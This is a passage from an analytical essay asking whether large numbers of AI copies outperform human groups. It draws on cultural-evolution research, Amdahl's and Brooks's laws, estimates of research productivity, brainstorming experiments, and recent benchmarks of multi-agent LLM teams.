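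Laboratory experiments don't settle the question either. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe three sets in which people who could learn from more predecessors built up more skill on complex tasks. In one, the first generation were experts, and groups with fewer people to learn from lost that expertise faster. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports that paper planes flew further over the generations when each participant saw one predecessor's plane, but not when participants saw two or four, perhaps because comparing several designs overloaded their memory. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, a later modelling study, still calls the population hypothesis "highly debated" and notes that it may hold better for food producers than for hunter-gatherers.

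Grace's argument survives this dispute because neither side doubts that Bob lives on inherited knowledge. It remains uncertain how much a society gains from additional people, and both sides give reasons to think that a head count is a poor measure of that gain. A million AI copies that never shared what they learned would get no such gain from their numbers.

### Exact copies in Henrich's formula

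Loading a model's weights onto another machine copies them perfectly. As Henrich notes, perfect replication removes both error and variation, so α and β are both zero, and so is the change in skill. A group of copies that only copied one another would keep its skills but never improve them.

Working copies vary because they meet different problems and try different solutions. If every copy could adopt the best copy's version exactly, the loss would vanish and the gain would remain, so even a small group would keep improving at a difficult skill. In the model, a human population can do that only if it is large. However, a thousand copies would gain 7.5β in each round and a million would gain 14.4β, so having a thousand times as many copies would not quite double the rate of improvement.

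Henrich designed the formula for bone tools and arrows, so treating those figures as a forecast would be rash. The formula assumes that everyone copies a single best performer. Groups that can combine several members' discoveries may do better, depending on how the discoveries get from one copy to another.

### Five ways to share a lesson

| Method | What other copies receive | Do the weights change? | Main difficulty |
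|---|---|---|---|
| Written note | A summary by the copy that made the discovery | No | It omits whatever that copy did not think to write down |
| Shared database | A searchable collection of notes and results | No | Each copy must find the right entry and judge whether it is true |
| Replayed record | Everything the first copy read and did | No | Records are long, and most of them are uneventful |
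| Training on pooled experience | A new version of the model | Yes | Someone must choose good examples, and new training can damage old skills |
| Averaged updates | The combined changes that many copies' experience calls for | Yes | All the copies must begin each round with the same weights |

People use the first two methods constantly. Copies read faster. Genewein and colleagues point out that current language models can take in several books in seconds. But volume is a problem for copies too. If 1,000 instances each write a 500-word note every day, they produce 15 million words in a month, as much as 150 long books. An instance that has to fix one bug should not read every note first, so it relies on a search, which may miss the note it needs. The instance may also find two notes that contradict each other, as an employee might in a badly kept company handbook.

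Human institutions find it harder to match the full record that an AI instance can leave behind. When the engineer who understood the billing system quits, her colleagues may have her documents and emails, but not what she saw and tried over ten years. An operator can store all of an AI instance's inputs and outputs, and other instances can go through them later. Genewein and colleagues count this among the advantages of digital intelligence.

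Training on pooled experience turns such records into skill. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by training repeatedly on games it played against itself. Board games suit this method because the rules determine who won. Most office work has no such exact measure of success. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a shortage of reliable evaluation could stall AI systems that learn from their own output.

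Averaged updates have no close human equivalent. Suppose two copies share a weight of 0.500. Training on one copy's experience would raise it by 0.020, and training on the other's would lower it by 0.010. A central computer averages the two changes, raises the weight by 0.005, and sends 0.505 to both copies. It does this for every weight, and then the next round begins. Developers already use this method to spread the training of a large model across many processors.

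Averaging the copies' changes works best for lessons that many copies have learned. If one copy in 1,000 meets a rare fault and needs a change of 0.020, while the other 999 need none, the average change is 0.00002. The developer would have to single out the rare case and repeat it in training, and somebody would first have to notice that it matters. In the short term, a note saying "check the clock settings" would be more useful.

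### A sentence and a trillion weights

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has made the best-known comparison between these methods and human speech. In talks and interviews since 2023, he has estimated that a sentence carries around 100 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Copies of a model with a trillion weights can share roughly a trillion bits, because each copy can pass on a change to every weight.

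If a speaker finishes a 100-bit sentence every ten seconds, speech carries 10 bits a second. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 16 trillion bits. Reciting them at that rate would take about 50,000 years without a break, while a fast data-centre connection that carries 400 billion bits a second would send them in 40 seconds.

The comparison is right about how much data each channel can carry, but it overstates the difference in what the two sides learn. Most of those 16 trillion bits are redundant, because the receiving copy already has nearly the same weights. One sentence is enough to pass on the news that a supplier has changed a part number. AI's advantage is greatest for skills that are hard to describe, like the ones Collins's laser builders could not learn from written instructions, because a change to the weights can transfer a skill that nobody can put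 into words.

Using speech as the human example also understates what people can do, because a printed article can reach a million readers without a million conversations. But print doesn't speed up reading, and each reader still has to study the article and practise what it teaches. Language does have one advantage, which is that it works between minds that differ. A chemist can learn from a historian, and a person can learn from an AI, but a weight update made for one model won't work in a model with a different design.

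### A central model that learns from its copies

Dwarkesh Patel applies this kind of sharing to a whole company in *What fully automated firms will look like*. Google's human chief executive learns about the company from filtered reports, dashboards and meetings. Patel imagines a central AI in the same job that keeps sending out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbing what they learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision. He compares it to Tesla's self-driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. The central AI could also read written summaries, exchange internal states directly with its copies, or edit particular weights to insert an insight. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

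Patel is right that people can't copy knowledge directly into one another's brains, a handicap that merging would remove. Each person has to spend years or decades learning what others already know, and Patel suggests this may be why top achievers in many fields are getting older.

The scheme is difficult because if a million copies each work for a day, the central model has a million working days of experience to absorb before the next day. It can train on all of it, which takes a great deal of computing power, or rely on summaries, which leave things out, as the filtered reports that reach a human chief executive do. Some of the lessons will also conflict. If one copy learns that its client likes frequent phone calls and another learns that its client hates them, a merged model that retains only the average will serve both clients badly.

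A wide channel may also have drawbacks. Patel suggests in a footnote that AI systems might do better to keep communicating in something like words, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into an insight. Genewein and colleagues cite a similar argument by N. Lawrence, who thinks people form deep models of the world partly because they can communicate so little of what they know. Genewein and colleagues find it unclear whether training on human writing gives AI enough of the same abstractions. Muthukrishna and Henrich worry that if everyone in a human group can copy everyone else, they may all settle on the same methods and leave fewer differences to combine. They expect more contact to keep helping for now because real societies are so loosely connected, but a firm whose copies merged every night would be far more tightly connected than any society they studied.

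### What deployed models do in late 2026

Patel is describing future systems. In the standard method that Genewein and colleagues describe, developers train a model in several stages and then freeze its weights. Users get more out of the frozen model by giving it documents, search tools and time to reason, but its weights don't change as it works. Some people loosely call the build-up of reusable notes and documents "continual learning", though the model itself need not change.

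If one instance works out on Monday why the payment system crashes, an instance that starts on Tuesday will know the reason only if it finds a note. Copies can learn the lesson without relying on a note only if the developer has kept the record, may lawfully use it, and chooses to include it in a later training run. Every copy of the new version then has whatever the model learned from that training.

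Human groups currently have the advantage on this point. Each of 1,000 employees learns from every working day, without anyone arranging it, and is usually better at the job after a year. A thousand instances of a frozen model use the same weights all year, though their notes may improve a great deal. Employees pass on their lessons slowly and incompletely, while an instance's lessons may take months to be added to the weights but are then available to every instance.

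Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the missing ingredients that researchers are "frantically working" to add. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on new material loses earlier skills. If developers overcome it, instances could learn on the job like people and share what they learn in a way people cannot. That would end the human advantage, even if the number of copies a company can run stayed the same.

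### Watching is not the same as doing

Storing everyone's experience does not guarantee that others can learn from it. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching someone else make decisions can be "causally insufficient" for learning to make them oneself.

Suppose a mechanic hears a grinding noise and replaces a bearing, and the machine then works. The log records the replacement and the result, but not the noise that prompted the repair. A model trained on thousands of such entries may learn that replacing bearings fixes machines. If it is then put in charge of repairs, it will replace bearings in machines whose real fault is a blown fuse.

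Part of this problem is smaller for AI copies than for people, because an operator can record everything the first copy had in front of it, including the sound. But even a complete record shows only the results of the choice the copy made, not what would have happened if it had left the bearing alone, and a learner often needs to try the alternative. Copies could divide the trials, with some replacing bearings and others testing fuses, and then pool the results. They would need spare machines and time to do this, as human mechanics would.

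### Inheriting culture by reading it

Most of an AI's knowledge comes from people. Bob inherited the discoveries made since Alice's time, and a language model trained on a large part of the internet has inherited many of them too. This weakens Grace's argument as a reply to the argument from copying. If people are powerful because of their shared knowledge, that knowledge gives them an advantage over AI only to the extent that AI lacks access to it.

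Grace lists several parts of the inheritance that reading may miss. People pick up habits and customs by living among others, and they learn directly from teachers. They also inherit objects that contain other people's thinking, which a model does not acquire by reading about them. A factory's owner, for example, benefits from its engineers' design work even if nobody wrote that work down and the owner could not explain it.

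She thinks AI systems could probably get these things too, if people gave them the same opportunities. An AI could run the factory and be taught by an experienced worker. Each lesson would take time, but later copies would not have to repeat it. Her guess that AI will extract more from humanity's stockpile than people do therefore seems reasonable, though it remains a prediction for skills that few people have recorded.

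Humans can also learn from AI. Grace expects AI systems that are only moderately better than people to sell their work, as people do, so their discoveries would mostly become shared knowledge. She sees no more reason for them to build up a separate body of knowledge than for a household to do so today. Patel expects firms to guard what their AI has learned, because once anyone can copy workers, private knowledge is what protects a business. He notes that General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers but could not get the driving model, or the millions of hours of driving behind it, without stealing them.

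Both could be right about different kinds of knowledge. A company that sells a new drug reveals a lot about it to everyone, including competitors. The skill its AI acquired while finding the drug can stay in the weights, available to every copy the company runs but to nobody outside. Rival companies' models would have to learn from each other much as people do, by reading what the other company publishes and studying what it sells.

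## What people gain by working in parallel

The reply's second premise is that people working in parallel already get the benefits that AI copies would get. Even if a company's staff share everything they learn, the company still has to turn extra staff into extra output. A thousand people can do more than one, but it is much less clear whether they can do a thousand times as much, or thirty times, or four. Formulas from computing, software management and economics each describe a different reason that a group's output grows more slowly than its headcount.

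### Work that does not split

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can run on many of them at once. Amdahl's law applies equally to people. If n workers can share out a fraction p of a job evenly, and the rest is serial work, they finish the job faster than one worker by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

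Suppose a job takes one person 100 hours, of which 95 are work that can be split. Sixteen people could do that work in just under 6 hours, but the other 5 hours can't be split, so the whole job would take them about 11 hours, a speed-up of about 9. A thousand people could do the shared work in less than six minutes, for a speed-up of 19.6. The speed-up could not exceed 20 with any number of people, because the job would still take at least 5 hours.

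Amdahl's law describes a job of fixed size, but larger groups usually take on larger jobs. A hospital that hires ten times as many surgeons can treat ten times as many patients, even though it doesn't finish each operation ten times faster. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point about processors in 1988. If the serial part stays at 5 hours while the rest of the job grows, a thousand people can do 95,000 hours of divisible work in the same 100 hours. The law's limit therefore matters most when everyone is waiting for one result, such as a vaccine against a new disease.

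### The cost of talking to everyone

Amdahl's formula leaves out the time workers spend talking to one another. Fred Brooks learned that programmers need this time when he managed the development of an operating system for IBM in the 1960s. His book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) contains what people now call Brooks's law: "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Colleagues have to teach the new programmers, somebody has to divide the work again, and more people have to talk to one another. If every member of a group of n people has to coordinate with every other, the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2, which is 120 for 16 people and 499,500 for 1,000.

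Suppose every pair of people in a group needs to talk for ten minutes a week. In a group of 16, each person spends two and a half hours a week on this. In a group of 1,000, each person would need 166.5 of the week's 168 hours. If everyone works 40 hours, the group's total time left for the job is greatest with about 120 people, who each spend about half their working hours talking. With 241 people, no time is left.

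Firms with thousands of employees survive because most pairs of employees never talk. If each manager supervises ten people, 1,000 workers need 111 managers, and the whole firm has only 1,110 links between a person and their boss. But a message between workers in distant departments may have to pass through five managers. If each manager loses a tenth of what they receive, 59% of the message arrives. Companies also try to divide a product into parts whose makers only have to agree on how the parts fit together.

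Brooks's count is therefore a worst case. It is most accurate when every decision affects every other, as in the early design of a large program, which Brooks recommended leaving to one or two people.

### When researchers step on each other's toes

In research, two people can also waste effort by making the same discovery. Economists who study growth allow for this with a formula in which S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and θ is a constant:

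growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as technology advances, and λ describes how research input grows when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the input. If λ is 0.5, input grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many provide only ten times the input. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes".

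Published values of λ differ widely. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use 1 as their baseline and check their results with 3/4. They report that economists have reached no consensus on the value, and that one of them has considered a λ above 1, since researchers might benefit from having more colleagues. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, averaged the estimates from many earlier studies and got only about 0.2. They also found some evidence of publication bias.

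| λ | Input from 100 times the researchers | Input from 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline of Bloom and colleagues) | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 (their alternative) | 32 times | 178 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.2 (average found by Sequeira and Neves) | 2.5 times | 4 times |

None of these values is firm, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho explain why in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). In the United States from 1948 to 2014, the number of researchers and the productivity of the economy rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. When both grow this steadily, the data allow a fair estimate of the ratio of λ to β but not of either one alone. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.1 fits the long-run trend just as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.55. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 yearly figures provide about as much information about λ as three independent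 ones would. Their best estimate of λ is 1.33, but its standard error is more than 0.8, and they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers contributed nothing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also describes λ as hard to separate from diminishing returns to technological progress.

The value of adding researchers may also depend on how quickly they arrive. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplication would be worse if a country tried to double its research within a year than if it did so gradually. The historical data come from gradual growth, so they may make a sudden expansion look more productive than it would be.

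Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the more basic objection that formulas of this kind treat research as a single quantity that anyone can supply. If only the total quantity of research mattered, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Tadepalli's alternative model divides research into complementary tasks, so an abundance of work on one task cannot fully make up for a shortage on another. A group of any size gets stuck if nobody in it can do some essential task.

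### Four people in a room

Psychologists, unlike economists, can assign people to groups at random and compare the results. In 1957 Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone, if the group welcomes wild ideas and nobody criticises. Four people should think of more ideas than one, so the fair comparison is between a group of four and four people who work separately.

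Taylor, Berry and Block made this comparison in 1958 by having people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. The researchers then pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone, counting any repeated idea once. The pooled lists contained nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups' lists. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. People who worked separately did better in 18 of them. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

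Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why. The first tested whether people in a group let the others do the work. It gave 48 schoolboys in Tübingen 15 minutes to suggest how Germans and foreign guest workers might get on better. Some boys expected the researchers to assess them individually, and others expected only the combined output of four people to be assessed. The boys who expected individual assessment produced more ideas, but those in groups still did much worse than those who worked alone. The second experiment showed that fear of criticism makes people who work alone produce fewer ideas, but the third cast doubt on it as a major cause of the groups' losses. In the fourth, Diehl and Stroebe controlled whether people had to wait while others spoke, and waiting accounted for most of the loss. Someone who has to wait may forget an idea or decide that it isn't worth mentioning,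 and listening to others can interrupt their own thinking.

*Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) combined the results of earlier studies and found that productivity losses were larger in larger groups, and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down.

The four people in separate rooms were also working in parallel, so these results are not evidence against parallel work. They show that communication can hinder a group more than it helps. Much of the harm came from only one person being able to speak at a time, which is why writing helped. The experiments also gave communication little chance to be useful. Fifteen minutes is too short to build on a difficult idea, and schoolboys of the same age in the same town are unlikely to have much specialist knowledge to exchange.

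### Fifty thousand chess players

On some tasks, a group's result depends only on its best contribution. A larger group then does better only because its best member is likely to be better. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of 16 randomly chosen people will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. To benefit, the group also has to recognise which contribution is best.

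Chess is close to this kind of task, and a famous internet game in 1999 served as a test. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played White against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries that chose its moves by vote. The voters had a day for each move, an online forum to argue in, and recommendations from four strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

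The World lost, but it played far better than its average member could have. Kasparov wrote that he had never put so much effort into a game. Much of the World's strength came from Irina Krush, one of its young advisers, then 15. She organised a lot of analysis with people on the forum and suggested an important new move early in the game. Most of the 50,000 could contribute only by recognising her group's good suggestions.

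This was a single game, and the World chose its moves by a crude vote that counted a beginner as much as a master. It might have won with a better procedure. Still, tens of thousands of people with a day for each move lost to one man, though they made the game hard for him.

### Twenty-seven mathematicians

Ten years later, a much smaller group did better at a task that also looked hard to divide. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a research problem together in public, which led to the first Polymath project. He chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which concerns noughts and crosses in many dimensions. Roughly, once the board has enough dimensions, nobody can fill a fixed share of its cells without completing a line. Mathematicians had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods from another field, but Gowers wanted an elementary proof,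 and only for boards three cells wide.

Anyone could join in, and Gowers asked people to post small ideas without first working them out in private. Gowers and Michael Nielsen reported that 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments, totaling some 170,000 words, in 37 days. Gowers compared the experience to driving a car after years of pushing one. By the end of the 37 days, he could announce that they had probably solved the problem, and their method turned out to work for boards of any width.

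The participants avoided the problem that Diehl and Stroebe found, because nobody had to wait for a turn to write. They also knew different things, so an idea that one person couldn't work out could be routine for another. But the project had no control group, so we can't know how long Gowers would have taken alone or with two colleagues. The volunteers included Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, and few other groups of 27 would be as strong. Anyone could join, but the group that did the work was small enough for everyone to read most of what the others wrote. Keeping up with 800 comments was already a burden, and a thousand contributors posting at the same rate would have written about 30,000, which is more than anyone could have followed.

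### What large teams produce

Experiments and public games provide little evidence about ordinary research, where teams can last for years. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) compared more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They classed a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without citing the earlier work it built on, as if it had made that work unnecessary. They classed it as developing existing ideas if later papers usually cited it together with that earlier work.

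Work by larger teams was less disruptive. As team size rose from one to 50, the average disruptiveness percentile fell by about 70 points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software projects. The same scientists tended to produce less disruptive papers when they worked in larger teams, so the difference is not simply due to bold people preferring small teams.

The study doesn't show that adding members makes a team less inventive. Scientists choose a team's size to suit the project, and they may save their strangest ideas for projects that need few colleagues. The measure may also favour small teams. A paper with a long list of references gives later authors more chances to cite it alongside one of its sources, which lowers its score regardless of its content.

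Less disruptive work is also no less valuable. More than a thousand scientists signed the paper that reported the first direct detection of gravitational waves, which confirmed a prediction Einstein had made a century before. A small group had the idea for the detector, but it could not have built and run it alone. Large teams can do things small ones can't, but the results of Wu, Wang and Evans are a reason to doubt that a team of 50 does 50 times as much of everything a single scientist does.

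### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom and colleagues studied whole industries and the American economy. They measured research effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, so lower-paid researchers count for less. American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. They found that productivity growth per unit of research effort had fallen by a factor of 41.

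The best-known example of falling research productivity in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end, keeping up that rate took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. The paper's most conservative measure of effort gives a factor of 8. The paper also reports falling research productivity in crop yields, in medicine, and in more than 85% of the firms it covers.

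Growth might have fallen much further without the extra researchers, so these figures don't show that adding them was nearly useless. The figures reflect both duplication among researchers and the growing difficulty of the problems. A 1971 team would have found the chips of 2014 hard to design even if no other researchers had been duplicating its work.

The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling the count meant adding about 2,300 more. By 2014 a doubling meant adding billions. If progress is measured by transistors added, each researcher had become far more productive. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

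Erdil and colleagues go further and argue that the data for the whole economy are only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity at all. There are good reasons outside these data to believe that it does, since new drugs and faster chips plainly come from people who work on them. But neither defenders nor critics of the reply can use these data to estimate reliably how much progress comes from adding more people.

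### Is a corporation already a superintelligence?

Some people think the gains from organising are so large that superintelligence already exists. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) describes corporations as artificial creatures that take part in society as intelligent agents. He thinks the risk of a robot takeover is very small, and is more concerned with making corporations behave responsibly. In Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl says "superintelligence is already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. He thinks picturing superintelligence as a machine that works apart from people is a mistake, because engineers who build AI that way deprive it of human feedback and make it dangerous.

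*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* makes a similar case from how organisations behave. Economists often model organisations as having preferences, and organisations are very effective at getting what they prefer. The essay counts an organisation's computers as part of it, which strengthens the claim because a company can then become more intelligent by buying better software. It also reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, an AI risk researcher, that organisations are less versatile than people. For example, a firm that designs excellent engines usually can't write a good novel.

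Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thinks the answer depends on how well a task can be divided. He grants that corporations are strongly superhuman at tasks like designing passenger aircraft, where Boeing can do far better than any one of its engineers. But a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than let its strongest player play, and it would still have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Kasparov's game against the World.

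He believes that planning a company's strategy is more like Go than designing an aircraft. Companies often follow a worse plan than one an individual employee can see, and nobody knows a reliable way to combine many people's strategic judgments into a judgment better than the best individual's. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, can do this for some forecasts, but few companies use them.

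Grace argued that the usual case for AI risk would also make corporations an existential threat. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied briefly that "humans can't stack into superintelligent corps", and that if they could, people would need to give those corporations good values. This answers Grace only if corporations can't become superintelligent. Soares did not argue for that claim there, so its support has to come from arguments like Yudkowsky's.

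Part of Yudkowsky's argument also applies to AI. If a thousand Go players are hardly better than the strongest of them because the game can't be split into separate tasks, then a thousand copies of an average Go program will face the same problem. He expects a superintelligence to be better at strategy because it thinks faster or has a better mind, and because it can put more computing power into a single mind. Running more copies would not by itself provide any of these advantages. So someone could accept that corporations are poor strategists and still hold that AI gains little at strategy just from running more copies.

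### Experts who need one another

The strongest case for the power of human organisations is that they combine people with different skills. An oil company needs a geologist to work out where oil might be, a geophysicist to survey the rock, and a petroleum engineer to get the oil out. Without any one of them, the company will probably have nothing to sell. The three together achieve far more than three times what one could achieve alone, because one alone could achieve almost nothing. But if the company keeps adding engineers to the same well, they'll eventually get in each other's way.

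Amdahl's law and the λ formula both assume that workers are interchangeable, so they leave out the gains from specialization. Tadepalli's model comes closer because its tasks complement one another, as the work of Boeing's engineers does. A passenger aircraft requires specialists in wings, engines, metals, software and safety testing, and nobody lives long enough to become expert in all of them. Dividing the work therefore saves time and also lets people build something that one person could not finish in a lifetime.

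This makes Soares's statement look too sweeping if it covers every task, but it doesn't make Boeing a superintelligence. Boeing is far better than any individual at building aircraft, but much worse than the best individuals at many other things. A reader's comment on the AISafety.info article goes further, suggesting that a clever enough organisation of human-level minds could imitate a deeper mind, or even a faster one. Imitating a deeper mind may be possible, and the Polymath proof might be a small example, though a single excellent mathematician could probably have found it eventually. Imitating a faster mind is much harder to believe, because people in an organisation still think at human speed and then have to explain their results to someone else.

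People also specialise partly because they learn slowly. The oil company needs three experts because each spent years on one subject. If a single AI model had learned all three professions, one instance could combine that knowledge without consulting another. The most impressive gain human teams get from numbers would then come from overcoming a limitation the model did not have, so adding more instances would not produce that gain again.

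## What AI copies gain by working in parallel

The reply's third premise is that groups of AI copies meet the same limits as groups of people. Most of the evidence on this is recent. Since late 2025, researchers have tested hundreds of combinations of model, task and agent team (several agents working on one task), and AI companies have put as many as 10,000 agents on a single problem. Most of the large projects lack the proper comparisons that the small-team tests include, but they show what happens at sizes where human groups need managers, departments and meetings.

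### Independent attempts, peers and leaders

Most agent teams follow one of three designs. In the simplest, every agent attempts the task alone, and a program collects the answers or picks the most common one. In a team of peers, the agents read each other's messages, usually over several rounds, and try to agree on an answer. In the third, a leader splits the task, gives each worker a part and combines the results. Some teams have a leader but also let the workers message each other.

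People use all of these arrangements. An architecture competition collects independent attempts, a jury is a group of peers, and a building site has a leader and workers.

Communication also uses up resources for AI agents, as it did for Brooks's programmers, but mainly tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word, and developers usually charge by the token. If every agent reads what every other agent has written, the total reading grows with the number of pairs of agents, so a large team of peers can use most of its token budget on messages to one another.

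### What a fair test needs

A team uses more computing power than a single agent, and may do better for that reason alone. Suppose an agent solves a hard problem on 30% of its attempts, and a program can reliably recognise a correct solution. Five separate attempts would then solve it 83% of the time, as long as one failure doesn't make the next more likely. If a team of five discussed the problem and solved it 60% of the time, it would do twice as well as one agent, but the discussion would have made it less successful than five agents working separately. The brainstorming experiments controlled for this by comparing four people in a group with four people in separate rooms.

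Many studies of agent teams have been less careful. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine of them. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten an agent that answered only once, but in 53 of these the team's advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several separate attempts. The teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a single agent given repeated attempts or a matched budget.

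One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, found that debate between agents improved on a single answer but did worse than a simple vote, which took less computation. Across 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single answer was right 67% of the time on average. Five agents that answered, read one another's answers and then answered again were right 71.5% of the time. A vote on their first answers was right 74.7% of the time.

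Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a reason to expect this. If every agent receives the same question and the same documents, talking cannot give the group any information it lacked. It is only a way to spend more compute on the same material. To see how much it spends, let K agents debate for T rounds, reading all the others' latest answers each time. The debate uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

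separate attempts, where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that goes into the written answer and the rest is the question. If r is one half, five agents debating for two rounds cost as much as 20 separate attempts, and 20 agents cost as much as 230. The term K(K − 1) is Brooks's count of pairs, doubled because each member of a pair reads the other.

Whether a debate helps also depends on how accurate the agents already are. Suppose one round corrects 20% of the wrong answers but changes 10% of the right ones to wrong. Agents that start out right 40% of the time would improve to 48%, but agents that start at 80% would fall to 76%, because they have more right answers to lose. With these figures, debate helps only agents that start below about 67%. This calculation is only rough, because real agents' chances of changing their minds depend on what their peers say.

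An equal-compute test does not measure how much time a team saves. A single agent writes one token at a time, so 20 attempts take it about 20 times as long as one, whereas 20 copies can make them all at once. A company with a deadline might pay for a team that is wasteful but fast. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore counts time as a separate resource, along with tokens, money and several others, and notes that no comparison can hold all of them equal.

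### From financial analysis to Minecraft

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the designs on tasks that take many steps and need tools. It tested 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six sets of tasks and five designs: a lone agent, independent agents, peers, a leader with workers, and a leader whose workers could also talk to each other. The instructions, tools and maximum total number of steps stayed the same. If a lone agent could take 40 steps, for example, each agent in a team of four would get about ten.

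The table gives the best and worst team results for five of the six sets, as changes relative to the lone agent's success rate.

| Task | Lone agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (leader) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | −11% (independent) |
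| Fixing software | Above 45% for most models | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (leader, with workers talking) | −70% (independent) |

In financial analysis, a lone agent searched the news, company filings and other sources one at a time, and ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough. A leader could send workers to several sources at once. Each worker then had information the others lacked, so their reports were worth reading.

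The Minecraft tasks were short chains of dependent steps. A lone agent built a wall by looking up the recipe and placing six blocks in a grid. One team with a leader assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to build the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up the budget.

Amdahl's law explains why extra agents did not help with serial work, but it does not explain the 70% loss. The teams did worse because each agent had fewer steps. A developer who added agents without cutting each one's budget would more likely waste money than lose ability. A sensible user would also change how the independent agents' answers were combined. The program that collected them joined them together without voting or comparing, so a correct answer from one agent could not displace the others'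 mistakes.

Kim and colleagues report that teams tended to stop helping once a lone agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, which resembles the break-even point in the debate example. But with only six sets of tasks, the study can't separate the effect of a lone agent's ability from the effect of the type of work. On the planning tasks, for example, a lone agent succeeds fairly often, but the steps also have to be done in order. And on office tasks, peers still gained slightly even though a lone agent succeeded nearly 63% of the time. The study's statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results, although it picked the best design for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

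In the study, teams of agents failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a lone agent. The study's much larger figures for error amplification, 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for agents with a leader, are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused.

### More agents of the same model

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the size of a team from one to eight agents. The agents all ran on the same model, but each had its own invented personality, beliefs and expertise. They took turns discussing exam questions for three rounds, and each agent read everything said so far before contributing. The first agent then wrote the final answer.

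Teams built on the smallest models never gained from adding members. With models about ten times larger, accuracy typically rose to a peak and then fell. In one test on abstract algebra, accuracy was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers padded the discussions to equal length with filler text, so having more text to read could not alone explain the fall.

Each subject had only 17 questions, though, and the researchers ran each test three times, so the difference between four agents and eight is four answers out of 51. On logical reasoning, one of the larger models got 14 fewer answers right out of 51 with eight agents than with one, which is stronger evidence of a decline. Both model families date from 2024, and newer models may be less easily misled by a long discussion.

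The agents also spoke one at a time, which is what hurt Diehl and Stroebe's brainstorming groups. The study is evidence that adding more agents who take turns eventually stops helping, but it is weaker evidence about copies that divide a job and work at the same time.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for Brooks's law in software work. They gave eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, to teams of one to 32 agents. The tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members and then rose, and the authors call eight the efficient size.

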